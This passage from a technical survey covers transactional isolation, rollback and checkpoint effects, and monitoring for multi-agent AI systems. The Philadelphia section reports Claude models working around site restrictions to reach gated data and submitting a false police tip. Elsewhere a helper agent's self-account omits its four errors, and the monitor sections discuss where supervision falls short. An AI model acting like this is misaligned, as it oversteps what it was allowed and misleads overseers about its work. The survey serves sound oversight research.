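Contention explains much of the difference. Lyu and colleagues designed every pair of tasks to conflict, and optimistic validation led to 0.95 aborts per trial, or about 0.48 per agent. At that rate, Khan's formula gives roughly 51 percent more tokens, while Lyu and colleagues measured 83 percent more. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and tasks, but it suggests that frequent conflicts alone would have greatly increased token use under Khan's method too.

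Transaction length accounts for some of the rest. An abort usually wastes seconds of work in Khan's tests, where a transaction covers one generation, but can waste a whole task in Lyu and colleagues' tests.

Agents in the two studies also read very different amounts. Khan's agents mostly read one or two named items. In the cluster case, the agent making the trial copy first listed every service, so all three repairs conflicted with its reads, though only the repair to geo affected its work. A narrower check, like the predicate guard that Zheng and colleagues tested, could have ignored the other two repairs.

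Finally, the studies emphasize different measures. Khan mainly counts tokens, and an agent uses none while waiting for a lock. Lyu and colleagues also compare total time with that of serial execution, and waiting greatly affects this comparison. Khan's own estimate for 16 agents also shows the problem of waiting, as does Cursor's report that locks slowed 20 agents to the throughput of one to three.

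Strict isolation is affordable when each transaction is short and reads only a few items. It becomes expensive when a transaction covers a long task and includes everything the agent has read. Developers should try smaller transactions and narrower checks before giving up isolation to save money.

### The cost of missing reads

All these methods except serial execution depend on knowing what each agent has read. Lyu and colleagues cite S-Bus's finding that its tracking layer couldn't see 74 percent of reads. The S-Bus paper does report that figure, but the figure overstates the problem because, as described earlier, a log of the whole session covered nearly all the items that agents reported using.

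Khan identified hidden reads by comparing the shared items named in the agents' output with the items they had requested from the store. The share of reads that were hidden ranged from 51 to 84 percent across ten kinds of software task. This method is imperfect because an agent can name an item without using it or use an item without naming it.

The paper also defines "hidden" in two ways, as items the agent hadn't requested during the current step and as items it hadn't requested at any point in the session. Only the first definition fits the near-complete coverage of the session log.

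Keeping the whole session's log recovers reads from earlier steps, but the store can't determine which of those reads the agent still relies on, so it has to check them all. An agent can then lose its work because someone changed a file that it read an hour ago and no longer relies on.

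## Whether an agent should see its own unfinished and rolled-back work

An agent's context records what the agent has read and done, including changes it hasn't committed yet and changes the system has since undone. Databases have long-standing rules for both kinds of change. A transaction can read its own uncommitted writes, and if it aborts, the program starts again with fresh reads. Agents need the first rule at least as much as other programs do. The second is harder to apply, because rolling back a database or a folder of files doesn't change the agent's context.

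### Reading one's own writes

If the trip agent writes 600 to the budget and reads it again before committing, it should see 600, even while other agents still see 1,500. Snapshot isolation includes this rule. *Transactional Semantics with Zombies* (Scott, 2014) makes the same point about transactional memory, which lets parts of an ordinary program change shared memory in transactions. Without the rule, programmers would face artificial limits on the code they could put in a transaction.

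An agent that couldn't see its own uncommitted changes would soon make mistakes. Suppose a harness saves a coding agent's edits in a staging area but runs its searches on the committed files. The agent renames a function and searches for leftover uses of the old name. The search still finds all of them, so the agent renames everything again. A worktree avoids this because the agent reads and writes the same private copy. External effects have no such copy. If the system is holding an email until commit, the agent won't find it in the mail service's sent folder.

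### An update that sees its own results

Reading one's own writes can also cause trouble, as researchers at IBM discovered on Halloween in 1976. They were testing an update meant to give a 10 percent raise to every employee earning less than 25,000 dollars. The update read salaries it had already raised and raised them again, until everyone earned at least 25,000 dollars.

The database found employees through an index sorted by salary, starting with the lowest. Each raise moved an employee further along the index, where the search found them again, so an employee who started at $20,000 got three raises.

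| Visit | Salary found | New salary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 24,200 |
| 3 | 24,200 | 26,620 |

The right answer was 22,000. Isolation levels don't prevent this mistake, now called the Halloween problem, because they control what a transaction sees of other transactions, and only one was running. Databases prevent it by using the data as it was before the update began to decide which employees qualify. Later commands in the same transaction do see the raises.

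An agent can recreate the problem because it often carries out one update through many tool calls. Suppose it asks a payroll tool for the ten lowest-paid employees under 25,000, gives them raises, and asks again. The tool correctly includes the agent's own changes, so it returns many of the same people. The agent may notice the repeats, unless compaction has removed the earlier names from its context. A safer method is to save the full list of employees before changing anything and mark each one as done after their raise.

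### "Sent" or "queued"

When a system holds an email until commit, the email tool still has to return something to the agent. It could return what the real service would probably have returned. *On the Correctness of Transactional Memory* (Guerraoui and Kapałka, 2008) mentions that some systems might buffer an operation that can't be undone and guess its return value. Atomix instead returns a notice that the action is queued.

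The choice affects what the agent does next. If the tool returns "sent", the agent may tell a customer that a confirmation has arrived, or it may wait for a reply before committing. In the second case it will wait forever, because the email can't go out until the agent commits. An agent that knows the email is queued can finish the work that doesn't depend on a reply and then commit.

The best evidence on misleading tool results comes from Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and stopped an agent just after its first change to the apps' data. They then separately varied whether the tool's message reported success or failure and whether the change was actually in the database. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. The table shows how often the models completed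 the task across 1,040 runs of 65 tasks.

| State of the database | Success message | Failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

A false message in either direction lowered the success rate. The effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database for six of the eight models tested, while GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect.

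These figures don't directly measure the effect of returning "sent" for a queued email. In the experiment, a missing change stayed missing unless the agent made it again, whereas a staged email goes out at commit. The experiment also didn't test a "queued" message. The failure message stated that no data had changed, and that wording may explain part of the difference.

The agents' repeated requests are more relevant to staging. After a success message, they made the same request again in 52.7 percent of runs if the change was absent, but in only 10.4 percent if it was present. Many had presumably looked for the change and not found it. In a staging system, an agent that repeated its request would queue a second copy of the email, and the commit would release both. The agent therefore needs to see the staged messages in its mail, marked as unsent. Reporting a queued action as failed would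 also risk duplicates. In the 40 tasks where the agent's change had added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51.3 percent of runs after a false failure message, compared with 3.8 percent after a true success message.

Payments need a similar distinction after commit, because a bank can accept a request long before the money moves. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates an online shop whose payment systems temporarily disagree. A card charge can take minutes to settle or fail, and an agent that acts before then may charge the customer twice or ship goods that nobody pays for.

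A simple program that shipped at the first sign of payment handled 65.7 percent of the tasks correctly, the second-best accuracy among the policies compared. But it lost the most money on pairs of tasks that looked identical when the agent had to decide but turned out differently. A program that took irreversible actions only after an authoritative final status handled 85.4 percent correctly, and most of its losses came from charges that settled or failed only after the shipping deadline. On a smaller set of tasks, language models worked out the same strategy without being told and were right as often, although they lost about twice as much money. Only three models completed the test, so this is limited evidence that agents will use a status such as "submitted" sensibly.

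An accurate "queued" message doesn't help when the agent needs the result for its next step. If the agent only has to copy a booking number into an itinerary, the system can provide a placeholder and fill in the number at commit. If the agent needs the price to decide whether to book a hotel, a placeholder is useless, and the agent has to ask for a quote first.

### How a doomed transaction does harm

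A database transaction that reads inconsistent data usually does little damage, because the database aborts it before it can commit. Guerraoui and Kapałka show why an abort may come too late when the transaction is part of an ordinary program.

In their example, the program stores two numbers, x and y, and every transaction keeps y equal to x squared. At the start, x is 4 and y is 16. Transaction 1 changes x to 2 and y to 4 and commits. Transaction 2 reads x before the change and y after it, so both values it reads are 4. The system will later abort transaction 2, but two things can happen before it does.

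- If transaction 2 calculates 1/(y - x), it divides by zero and may crash the whole program.
- If it clears a row of memory cells, starting at cell x and stopping before cell y, it clears cell 4, moves on to cell 5, and has already passed its stopping point. It keeps going and may erase memory that belongs to other parts of the program.

Neither could happen with a consistent pair of values, because y would always be larger than x. Guerraoui and Kapałka therefore propose opacity, which has three requirements:

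- each committed transaction appears to happen at a single moment between its start and its end;
- other transactions never see anything an aborted transaction did;
- every transaction sees a consistent state throughout, even if it later aborts.

Hiding uncommitted work doesn't guarantee opacity, because it still allows read skew. An agent that reads two committed files an hour apart can get versions that are inconsistent with each other unless both come from one snapshot.

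Adya's EPL-3 level requires a running transaction to read consistent data. A transaction can run at one level and commit at a stricter one. If the system can't provide a consistent value, it must abort the transaction before the read. But EPL-3 lets a transaction with consistent reads continue even when its own writes mean it can no longer commit. Adya saw no harm in that. For an agent, the extra work could mean another hour of paid inference, so the system should notify the agent as soon as its transaction can't succeed.

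### When memory survives an abort

How much consistency a doomed transaction needs depends on whether the program's local variables, its private working memory, keep their values after an abort. Attiya, Gotsman and colleagues (2014), in *Safety of Live Transactions in Transactional Memory*, asked what a system must guarantee so that a program never behaves in a way it couldn't if each transaction ran alone in a single step. The system needs a form of opacity if local variables keep their values, but a weaker condition called TMS (transactional memory specification) is enough if the system rolls them back. They proved that no weaker condition would be enough in either case.

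Suppose one transaction raises a flight's price while another raises a hotel's. Two agents check both prices during the updates, and both agents later abort. The first sees the new flight price and the old hotel price, which implies that the flight price changed first. The second sees the old flight price and the new hotel price, which implies the opposite. Each view is consistent on its own, but no single order of the updates fits both.

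If both agents forget what they saw, nobody can discover the contradiction, and TMS allows it. If they remember, they can compare what they saw or act on incompatible beliefs. Opacity rules out the contradiction by requiring one order of events that fits every transaction, including the aborted ones.

An agent's context is its closest equivalent to local variables, and it normally survives a rollback. This suggests that agents need opacity, but that is an inference from theorems about ordinary programs. Attiya and colleagues also don't cover nested transactions or programs that abort a transaction on purpose, and both could be common in agent systems.

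Opacity wouldn't fully solve the problem either. It ensures that an agent's reads were consistent when it made them, but they may be out of date by the time it tries again. The agent's context also still contains its own writes, which the rollback removed from the database. A programmer can write code that discards a variable after an abort, but a language model has to work out from the text which earlier results no longer hold.

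### Containing the damage instead

Scott argues that opacity is stricter than necessary. A transaction that has read inconsistent data but hasn't yet aborted is called a zombie. It may behave unpredictably, but it is harmless if the system keeps its effects inside a sandbox. The zombie can keep running as long as the system checks its reads before an error or any other visible effect can escape, and often enough to stop an endless loop.

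Checking less often can save a lot of time. *Zombies Are Our Friends* (Scott, 2015) cites one system that became 1.7 times as fast and another that became 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast. But a zombie can do things inside its sandbox that the programmer never intended, so proving such a system correct requires rules about what zombies may do.

Systems such as Atomix and Cordon could provide a similar sandbox for agents. An agent could work with inconsistent information for a while, as long as the system checked its reads before releasing a payment or an email. But Scott's argument assumes that what a zombie read has no effect after the abort. If the agent's context survives, a false belief in it can influence the next attempt, so someone has to decide what should stay in the context after an abort.

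### Keeping or removing failed attempts

Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, argues for leaving failed actions and error messages in the context. While building Manus, a general-purpose agent whose typical task takes about 50 tool calls, Ji found that a model is less likely to repeat a failed action if it can see the failure. Editing old text also prevents the reuse of earlier computation. At the time, reading new text with Claude Sonnet cost ten times as much as reading text the provider had already processed.

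The same article warns that models imitate the patterns in their context. When Manus reviewed 20 résumés in a row, it often repeated similar actions just because it had done so before. Ji gives no measurements for either claim, and the two conflict when the pattern is a series of failures.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models copy their own mistakes. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers as they named the words one by one. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect with a correct history but still got worse when it contained errors.

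Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without such reasoning, removing the history helped. The first result is reassuring about current reasoning models, but the task was very simple, and nothing in the history marked the wrong answers as wrong, whereas a failed tool call usually comes with an error message.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied failures of that kind in *The Cost of Failure*, using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1 percent of tasks when its history contained no failed actions and 6.7 percent when failures took up at least 40 percent of the text. Hard tasks cause more failures, so this comparison can't show that the failure text itself lowers the success rate. To test that, the researchers paused runs partway through and added either failed actions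 with error messages or neutral turns of the same length. Neither addition changed the simulated house or the number of actions left. The table shows the percentage-point change in the success rate when the text was added at two stages.

| Turns added | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -4.3 to -4.7 | -0.9 to -2.3 | 2.0 to 3.8 |
| 2 | -5.7 to -6.0 | -3.0 to -3.8 | 1.9 to 3.0 |
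| 3 | -8.2 to -8.8 | -5.6 to -5.9 | 2.6 to 2.9 |

Failures in the history do harm beyond making the context longer, but with three turns, length accounts for about two thirds of the loss. Deleting one real failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. These gains come from different sets of runs, so they don't show that the second deletion helped more than the first.

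Deleting a failed attempt can also lead an agent to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six very small models on tool calls and program repair. When a failed call and its error message were in the context, the models became more likely to repeat the call. Among four possible calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the text of the call itself, regardless of the message that followed. But deleting the attempt and starting again caused the most repetition, because a model given exactly the same context tends to make the same mistake.

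Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong worked best. It removed 76 percent of the increase and stopped exact repeats. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. The largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

Evidence from complete retries is mixed. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends clearing the context, based on a model in which a failed attempt raises the chance of error at every later step. If retries were independent, agents would have solved 98.6 percent of a set of programming tasks within three attempts, but they solved 81.2 percent. The model fits this gap if the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failure. However, some tasks are harder than others, and an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. This could produce a similar gap even if the old context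 did no harm.

Experiments that changed the context found less benefit. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context changed how programming agents failed but not how often they succeeded. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restarted failed puzzles with the history cleared, kept or rewritten as a structured summary, and found no effect on completion. The results were unstable, with 8 of 15 repeated runs ending differently. In all 24 summaries examined, the agent blamed faulty execution or missing observations and never proposed a different plan. A record of failure helps little if the agent draws the wrong lesson from it. Agents can still recover with old failures in their context, though. In *LEAF* (2026), a robot controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 kept its full history and recovered from 36 of 57 failed first attempts within two more tries.

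Experiments with edited histories may also misrepresent real use. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared agents that had done an earlier task with agents that read an account of one written by the researchers. The earlier experience was out of date in both cases. When the written account included a step that checked the saved result, 84 percent of agents made the same check in the new task, and 88 percent succeeded. Among agents that had done the earlier task, 30 percent checked and 46 percent succeeded. The studies by Sinha and colleagues and by Wang, An and colleagues also inserted text into the history, so their figures may not match the effect of an agent's own failures.

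### When the mistake is still there

Most of these experiments concern failures that changed nothing outside the context. Removing the record of a mistake is riskier when the mistake has had an effect that nobody has undone. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this on AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right entry for each slot. They took 319 unfinished plans in which an agent had saved a wrong entry. They changed only the history, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over, and measured how many of the next few unfinished slots ended up correct.

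| History given to the new agent | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unchanged, plus a note giving the mistake and the right entry | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right entry | 43.7% |

The rewritten history contained the right answer, yet it led to worse results than leaving the mistake in place. One likely reason is that the agent treated the slot as finished, but that can't fully explain the loss, because more of it came from other slots.

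The helpful note included the right answer, which real systems often lack. In a further test, a note that identified the error without giving the correct entry had no clear effect. The helpful note also differed from the rewritten history in its position and apparent author, so the experiment can't show that its truthfulness alone made the difference. It does show that a cleaned-up history can be harmful when the error is still present in the world.

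The two sides are therefore partly talking about different failures. If a tool rejected a call and nothing changed, the harness can shorten the record to the reason for the failure. If an action had an effect, the record has to stay until someone has dealt with that effect. After the failed trip, for example, the harness could replace the list of calls with this: "Trip aborted. Hotel cancelled and refunded. Flight ticket for 900 euros still valid; airline refused a refund." The agent would no longer read an old hotel confirmation as current, but it would still know about the ticket.

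The harness should write such a record from its logs and from fresh checks, because agents don't always notice their own mistakes. In the runs that supplied Pakhomov and colleagues' unfinished plans, agents declared 1,074 plans complete, but 393 of these contained an entry that was wrong even though the tool had confirmed saving it. A log can show what the agent saved, but not whether it was correct.

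### Forgetting after a restore

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which let an agent return to an earlier point after a crash or a bad decision. Restoring a checkpoint removes later events from the agent's context but can't undo the agent's actions in the outside world, so the agent may, for example, pay the same bill twice.

Ordinary programs avoid this by reusing the original request's idempotency key. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, note that a language model often writes a slightly different request the second time, perhaps with a new key, which the service treats as new. In their test, all 10 restored runs repeated an action that had already taken effect, while none of 10 runs without a restore did. The test used one model and simulated services, so it shows that the fault can occur but not how common it is. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports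 of repeated or leftover effects in all of them. None guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

One proposal is to keep a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a restore, the system compares each new request with the log. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, it returns the earlier result without acting again. If the request differs in an important way, such as the recipient of a payment, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. The system must also remember which single-use approvals the agent has already used, because a restored context may show them as unused.

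Zheng, Yang and colleagues haven't built this system, and it would rely on another language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It defines what pausing and resuming must preserve, uses a computer to check the definition, and measures how well five frameworks follow it.

If a log only blocks repeated actions, the agent would still have false beliefs about what it has already done until it tried to repeat an action. After a restore, the trip agent would plan with 1,500 euros when only 600 remained, and it might spend an hour comparing flights before the system stopped it from buying a second ticket. The harness can avoid this by updating the restored context, before the agent continues, to include the effects that were not undone.

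## What monitors and auditors should see

The logs that let a harness correct an agent's context are also useful to the people and programs that check the agent's work. These monitors need wider access than agents do. Isolation levels protect readers that build on what they read. If the meetings agent reads a hotel booking that later disappears, it may send a client to the wrong hotel, but a monitor reading the same booking only has to decide whether the trip should go ahead.

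Isolation levels restrict what transactions can read, but the database software that runs the transactions reads whatever it needs. Under optimistic validation, it examines a transaction's pending writes to decide whether the transaction may commit. During a rollback, it reads the old values it has logged. A monitor does much the same job for agents, so it makes more sense to treat it as part of that software than as another transaction.

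### Why a validator has to read pending work

A validator is a monitor that decides whether work may commit. Chen and colleagues give a formal reason why it needs to see the whole task. Let H be everything that has happened in a task so far, and let π(H) be the part that a particular monitor can see. Suppose that H breaks a rule, that another history H' doesn't, and that

`π(H) = π(H')`

The monitor can't reliably decide which of the two to allow, however capable it is.

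In the trip example, a monitor that checks each purchase separately receives the same request for a 700 euro hotel whether the flight costs 900 euros, for a total of 1,600, or 500 euros, for a total of 1,200. It will either block both trips or allow both, and either way it will be wrong about one of them. A monitor limited to committed state has even less information, because it sees nothing of either trip before commit.

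There is little evidence of what a tool will do before it runs and much better evidence afterwards, but a check made afterwards may come too late. Cordon's staged commit lets the validator check finished work before any message leaves the system.

### The trip before, at and after commit

When a monitor must read depends on when the system releases irreversible effects. Suppose the trip agent tries to commit both bookings without adding up the prices itself. The airline may issue the non-refundable ticket as soon as the agent requests it, or the system may hold the request until commit.

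| When the monitor reads | Ticket issued at once | Ticket request held until commit |
|---|---|---|
| Before either request goes out | Finds requests for 1,600 euros and can block the flight | Finds the same requests and can block the flight |
| At commit | Finds bookings for 1,600 euros but can recover only the 700 for the hotel | Finds a hotel booking and a held request, and can cancel both without loss |
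| After the trip has aborted | Finds a 900 euro ticket for a cancelled trip | Finds a cancelled hotel and a discarded request |

Holding the ticket request lets the monitor wait to decide until the agent has finished choosing. If the system can't hold the request, the monitor has to decide before the call, with less evidence.

An auditor reads later still and needs the records that a rollback removes. The committed state contains no trip, so to find out how the traveller lost 900 euros, the auditor needs both requests, the times the agent sent them, and the airline's refusal to refund the ticket. The times show that the agent requested the flight and the hotel together, which the auditor cannot learn from the final balance.

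### What early sight costs

A monitor that reads early will sometimes raise an alarm about work the agent was going to withdraw anyway. Suppose the agent holds two refundable hotels, at 700 and 500 euros, while it compares them, and then asks to buy the 900 euro flight. The pending total is 2,100 euros, but the agent plans to cancel the more expensive hotel, which would bring the trip to 1,400. A monitor that compares the pending total with the budget would block a trip that would end up within budget. A better rule would allow the ticket if the flight and at least one of the hotels together fit the budget. This rule still blocks the original purchase, where the only hotel cost 700.

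Monitors can also avoid some false alarms by concentrating on irreversible actions. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents that extend themselves, sorts effects into read-only, reversible, agent-reversible and irreversible. "Agent-reversible" means that the harness can restore the agent's own state, although the effect may already have been visible to the outside world. These classes help reviewers decide where to focus, but they don't establish that an action is harmless, since even a read-only tool can put a password into an agent's context.

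Early access also exposes private drafts. An agent may write down a customer's medical details and delete them before it finishes, but a monitor that copies every draft into its own log will keep them. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that sends observers redacted events, such as the start of a tool call or a decision about a permission, instead of its raw internal activity.

Redaction makes monitoring harder because it can make a harmful history look the same as a harmless one. Links between results can make up for some of the missing text. In Chen and colleagues' example of the leaked API key, a monitor that knows the log contains a secret could trace the secret to the Slack message without reading the key.

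### A supervisor for coding agents

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that supervise other agents. The system records every model call, tool call and change to the environment as an event. Each action produces two events, an intent when the agent issues it and an outcome when the result arrives. A supervisor can therefore, in principle, read the intent and stop the action before the result arrives.

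The test of live supervision used 479 pairs of programming tasks from a benchmark called CooperBench. The reference solutions in every pair conflict when Git tries to merge them, so the tasks were hard to do in parallel. Two Claude Haiku 4.5 agents worked in separate sandboxes, each on one task. Every five seconds, a stronger model received a summary of both agents' work, including the files they had changed and their last 25 tool calls. The stronger model could message an agent, discard its work, or restart it, if necessary from a copy of the other agent's files.

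| Arrangement | Pairs in which both tasks succeeded | Minutes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 57.2% | 28.4 |
| Two agents exchange messages | 28.8% | 19.8 |
| Two agents, supervised by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3% | 21.2 |
| Two agents, supervised by Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.7% | 24.2 |

Supervision greatly improved reliability, though a single agent was still slightly more reliable. Supervision also costs money, and Yu and colleagues note that on short tasks the supervisor can use more tokens than the agents it supervises.

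Part of the gain probably came from weakening the isolation between the two agents. When the supervisor tells one agent what the other is editing, or restarts it from the other's files, the supervisor is passing on pending work. If the other agent later abandons that work, the first has made a dirty read through the supervisor. A supervisor may need to read everything, but what it passes on should follow the same rules as any other information that agents share.

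The supervisor also has to judge work that is going well but isn't finished. After a coding agent renames a function, the program stays broken until the agent updates the code that calls it, so a failed test before then is weak evidence of a problem. The supervisor's prompt warns that "Over-intervention destroys progress" and describes repeated editing and testing as normal. But the prompt is inconsistent about when to intervene. One passage recommends restarting an agent that has failed in the same way five times, while another defines a loop as ten or more identical calls.

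A supervisor that looks every five seconds is too slow to stop most actions. When Yu and colleagues timed an agent on two other tasks, its tool calls took 0.2 seconds on average, so most would be over before the supervisor looked. Shepherd can roll back changes to files, but it can only record emails and other irreversible actions, which take effect as soon as the agent issues them. Yu and colleagues suggest elsewhere that an outside override could stop any irreversible action before it takes effect, but the system would have to hold each one until the supervisor answered.

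### Records that survive a rollback

Many databases log each undo they perform during a rollback. If the computer crashes halfway through, these entries show how far the rollback had got. The aborted transaction has no effect on the data, but its writes remain in the log.

A database's recovery log isn't enough for auditing an agent. It usually records writes but not reads, and an agent's reads often explain why it acted. Databases also delete or reuse old log files once they are no longer needed for recovery, but an audit may begin months later.

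Cordon keeps more of what an auditor needs. It seals an audit record when a task fails validation. After a failure, its recovery data must distinguish effects that were committed, aborted, pending or compensated. Chen and colleagues point out that file copies alone couldn't do this, because they don't show which results led to which actions or which messages were waiting to be sent.

MemTX quarantines drafts and records every repair in a rollback log, whether a transaction aborted or someone withdrew a committed record. Auditors should take an entry that marks an action as compensated to mean only that compensation is due. Li and colleagues verified that MemTX makes these entries, but a correct entry doesn't prove that a customer's money has moved.

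The data agent built by Sun and colleagues has an append-only workspace, where it can add results but not overwrite earlier ones. The workspace is an incomplete record because the agent adds only steps that have passed validation and discards failed attempts. It helps an auditor reconstruct how a committed result came about, but evidence of failed attempts would have to come from the execution traces that the system keeps separately.

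Shepherd's trace is also append-only, and it covers the agent's actions as well as its results. Storing it takes little space, since each event takes about 130 bytes and saved file changes take about as much space as the agent wrote. A computer-checked proof shows that execution only adds to the trace in a simplified model of the system. However, the proof doesn't cover the real storage, and Yu and colleagues compare discarding a branch of work to deleting a branch in Git. Anyone who relies on Shepherd for audits should therefore check that discarded work stays in the trace.

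Even a complete log can be hard to use. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) argues that logs in time order make it hard to see how an agent's actions and files depend on one another. Its prototype converts the logs into graphs of those dependencies, which would help an auditor trace a wrong payment back to the document that caused it.

An agent's own account can't replace the harness's log. In an experiment from *Harness as a Language* (2026), supervising agents asked each helper for a history of its work. One helper made four errors on a task that it eventually passed. Its history omitted all four, and a supervisor reading it would have concluded that the inbox contained nothing to mark.

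### Should agents be able to read the records?

An agent that can't read about its failures may repeat them, but the experiments with edited histories showed that seeing old failures can also lower an agent's success rate. MemTX's default settings use only read levels that hide drafts that failed a commit check, and Sun and colleagues leave failed attempts out of the agent's memory.

In one of Shepherd's applications, an optimizing agent repeatedly edits another agent's program to improve it. The optimizer can read the results of every failed edit but can't use a failed version as the starting point for a new one. If it proposes something very similar to an earlier failure, the system rejects the proposal unless the optimizer cites that failure and explains the difference. This method got the best results on four of five benchmarks, but the comparisons don't isolate the benefit of reading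 about failures.

A similar rule would suit most agents. They should be able to read the record to learn what happened, but have to check the current state before acting on anything in it. The trip agent needs to see the entry for its surviving ticket, but not another agent's abandoned drafts, which may contain private information or values no longer believed to be correct. No agent should be able to change or delete entries, because the auditor relies on them.

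### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes external effects that left the system without a check. Claude models took actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and in others it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

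Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

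The tip was in the recipient's records, but nobody there knew that it came from an AI model. So an effect can be visible outside the system for months without anyone recognizing it as a mistake. Anthropic could still connect the tip to a particular model and task, which suggests that some record of the run had survived. That record allowed a late correction but couldn't have prevented the submission. If detectives had acted on the tip in July, withdrawing it in October wouldn't have recovered the time they spent, which Trofimov and Novikov would call phantom compensation.

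The case is weaker evidence on other points. It isn't an isolation failure between agents, because it reportedly involved one model and one website, and no other agent read the model's unfinished work. Fortune's story doesn't give the date Anthropic discovered the tip, so we can't tell how much of the 81 days went to detection and how much to reporting. A handful of discovered cases also can't show how often agents do such things.

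It also doesn't prove that a check before submission would have worked. The model was instructed to carry out tasks on web pages, so a validator that compared the action only with those instructions might have approved the form. To block it, the validator would also have needed a rule against sending made-up information to real organizations.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is the strictest way to control external effects, and it suits tests that can run on copies of websites. An agent that books real trips needs the live web, so its system has to hold each form until a validator has read it.

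## Whether an isolation guarantee is a safety property

Holding a form until a validator has read it makes an agent safer in the everyday sense, because the agent does less harm. In computer science, "safety property" is a technical term, and a guarantee can meet its definition while preventing very little harm.

### The formal test

A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that no agent commits a decision based on a withdrawn balance. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every agent that keeps trying eventually books its trip. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction, and in 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made it precise.

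*Safety of Deferred Update in Transactional Memory* (Attiya, Hans and colleagues, 2013) applies the definition to transactions. It treats a property as a set of allowed histories and calls that set a safety property if it meets two conditions.

- Prefix closure: if the set contains a history, it also contains every shorter history that results from cutting off the end.
- Limit closure: if the set contains every finite stage of an endless history, it also contains the endless history.

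Together, these conditions mean that every violation appears after a finite number of events and that no later event can repair it. A program reading the log as it grows can therefore detect the violation when it happens.

Freedom from aborted reads passes this test, provided that an unfinished transaction counts as undecided. Take the unrecoverable history from earlier, in which the meetings agent commits before the trip agent aborts:

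`w1(b, 600) r2(b, 600) c2 a1`

The violation appears at `a1`, and no later event removes it. But a system can't refuse an abort if the trip agent has crashed, so it has to prevent the violation earlier by holding back `c2`. The rule for recoverable executions requires this, and it is also a safety property. It is easier to enforce because it forbids a commit, which the system controls.

Serializability passes or fails depending on when we apply it. Suppose the trip agent commits after all:

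`w1(b, 600) r2(b, 600) c2 c1`

The complete history gives the same result as running the trip agent first. But if we cut it off before `c1`, only the meetings agent has committed, and it relied on a balance that no committed transaction wrote. Serializability is therefore not a safety property if we check only the complete history. It becomes one if every prefix must pass the same check, which rules out this history.

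The same problem arises earlier with opacity, because opacity also covers running transactions. If the trip agent commits before the meetings agent does, the complete history passes, but the prefix ending at the meetings agent's read does not. As Attiya and colleagues explain, the standard definition of opacity requires every prefix to pass, which makes opacity a safety property.

Their own variant, du-opacity, also forbids reading from a transaction that hasn't started to commit. The difference matters when two agents write the same value. Suppose the trip agent writes 600 and starts to commit, the meetings agent reads 600, and the trip agent's commit then fails. While the meetings agent is still working, a third agent writes 600 and commits. Opacity allows the read because the third agent's write appears to justify it, but du-opacity forbids it because the third agent hadn't started to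 commit when the read happened.

Du-opacity is prefix-closed but fails limit closure in one unusual case. A transaction writes a new value and its commit call never returns. One reader reads the new value, while an endless series of others read the old one. Every finite prefix of this history has a valid order, which puts the readers of the old value before the write. The endless history has no valid order, because there is always another reader that must come before the write. Du-opacity is a safety property provided that every call eventually returns, even with an abort.

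### The price in progress

A system that aborts every transaction violates no isolation level, but it is useless. In *On the Liveness of Transactional Memory*, Bushkov, Guerraoui and Kapałka (2012) therefore also ask how much progress a system can guarantee. The strongest guarantee they consider is local progress, under which every process that keeps retrying a transaction eventually commits one, unless the process fails.

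There is a proof that no transactional memory can guarantee both opacity and local progress if processes can fail. A process can fail by crashing or by becoming "parasitic", meaning it keeps reading and writing forever without trying to commit.

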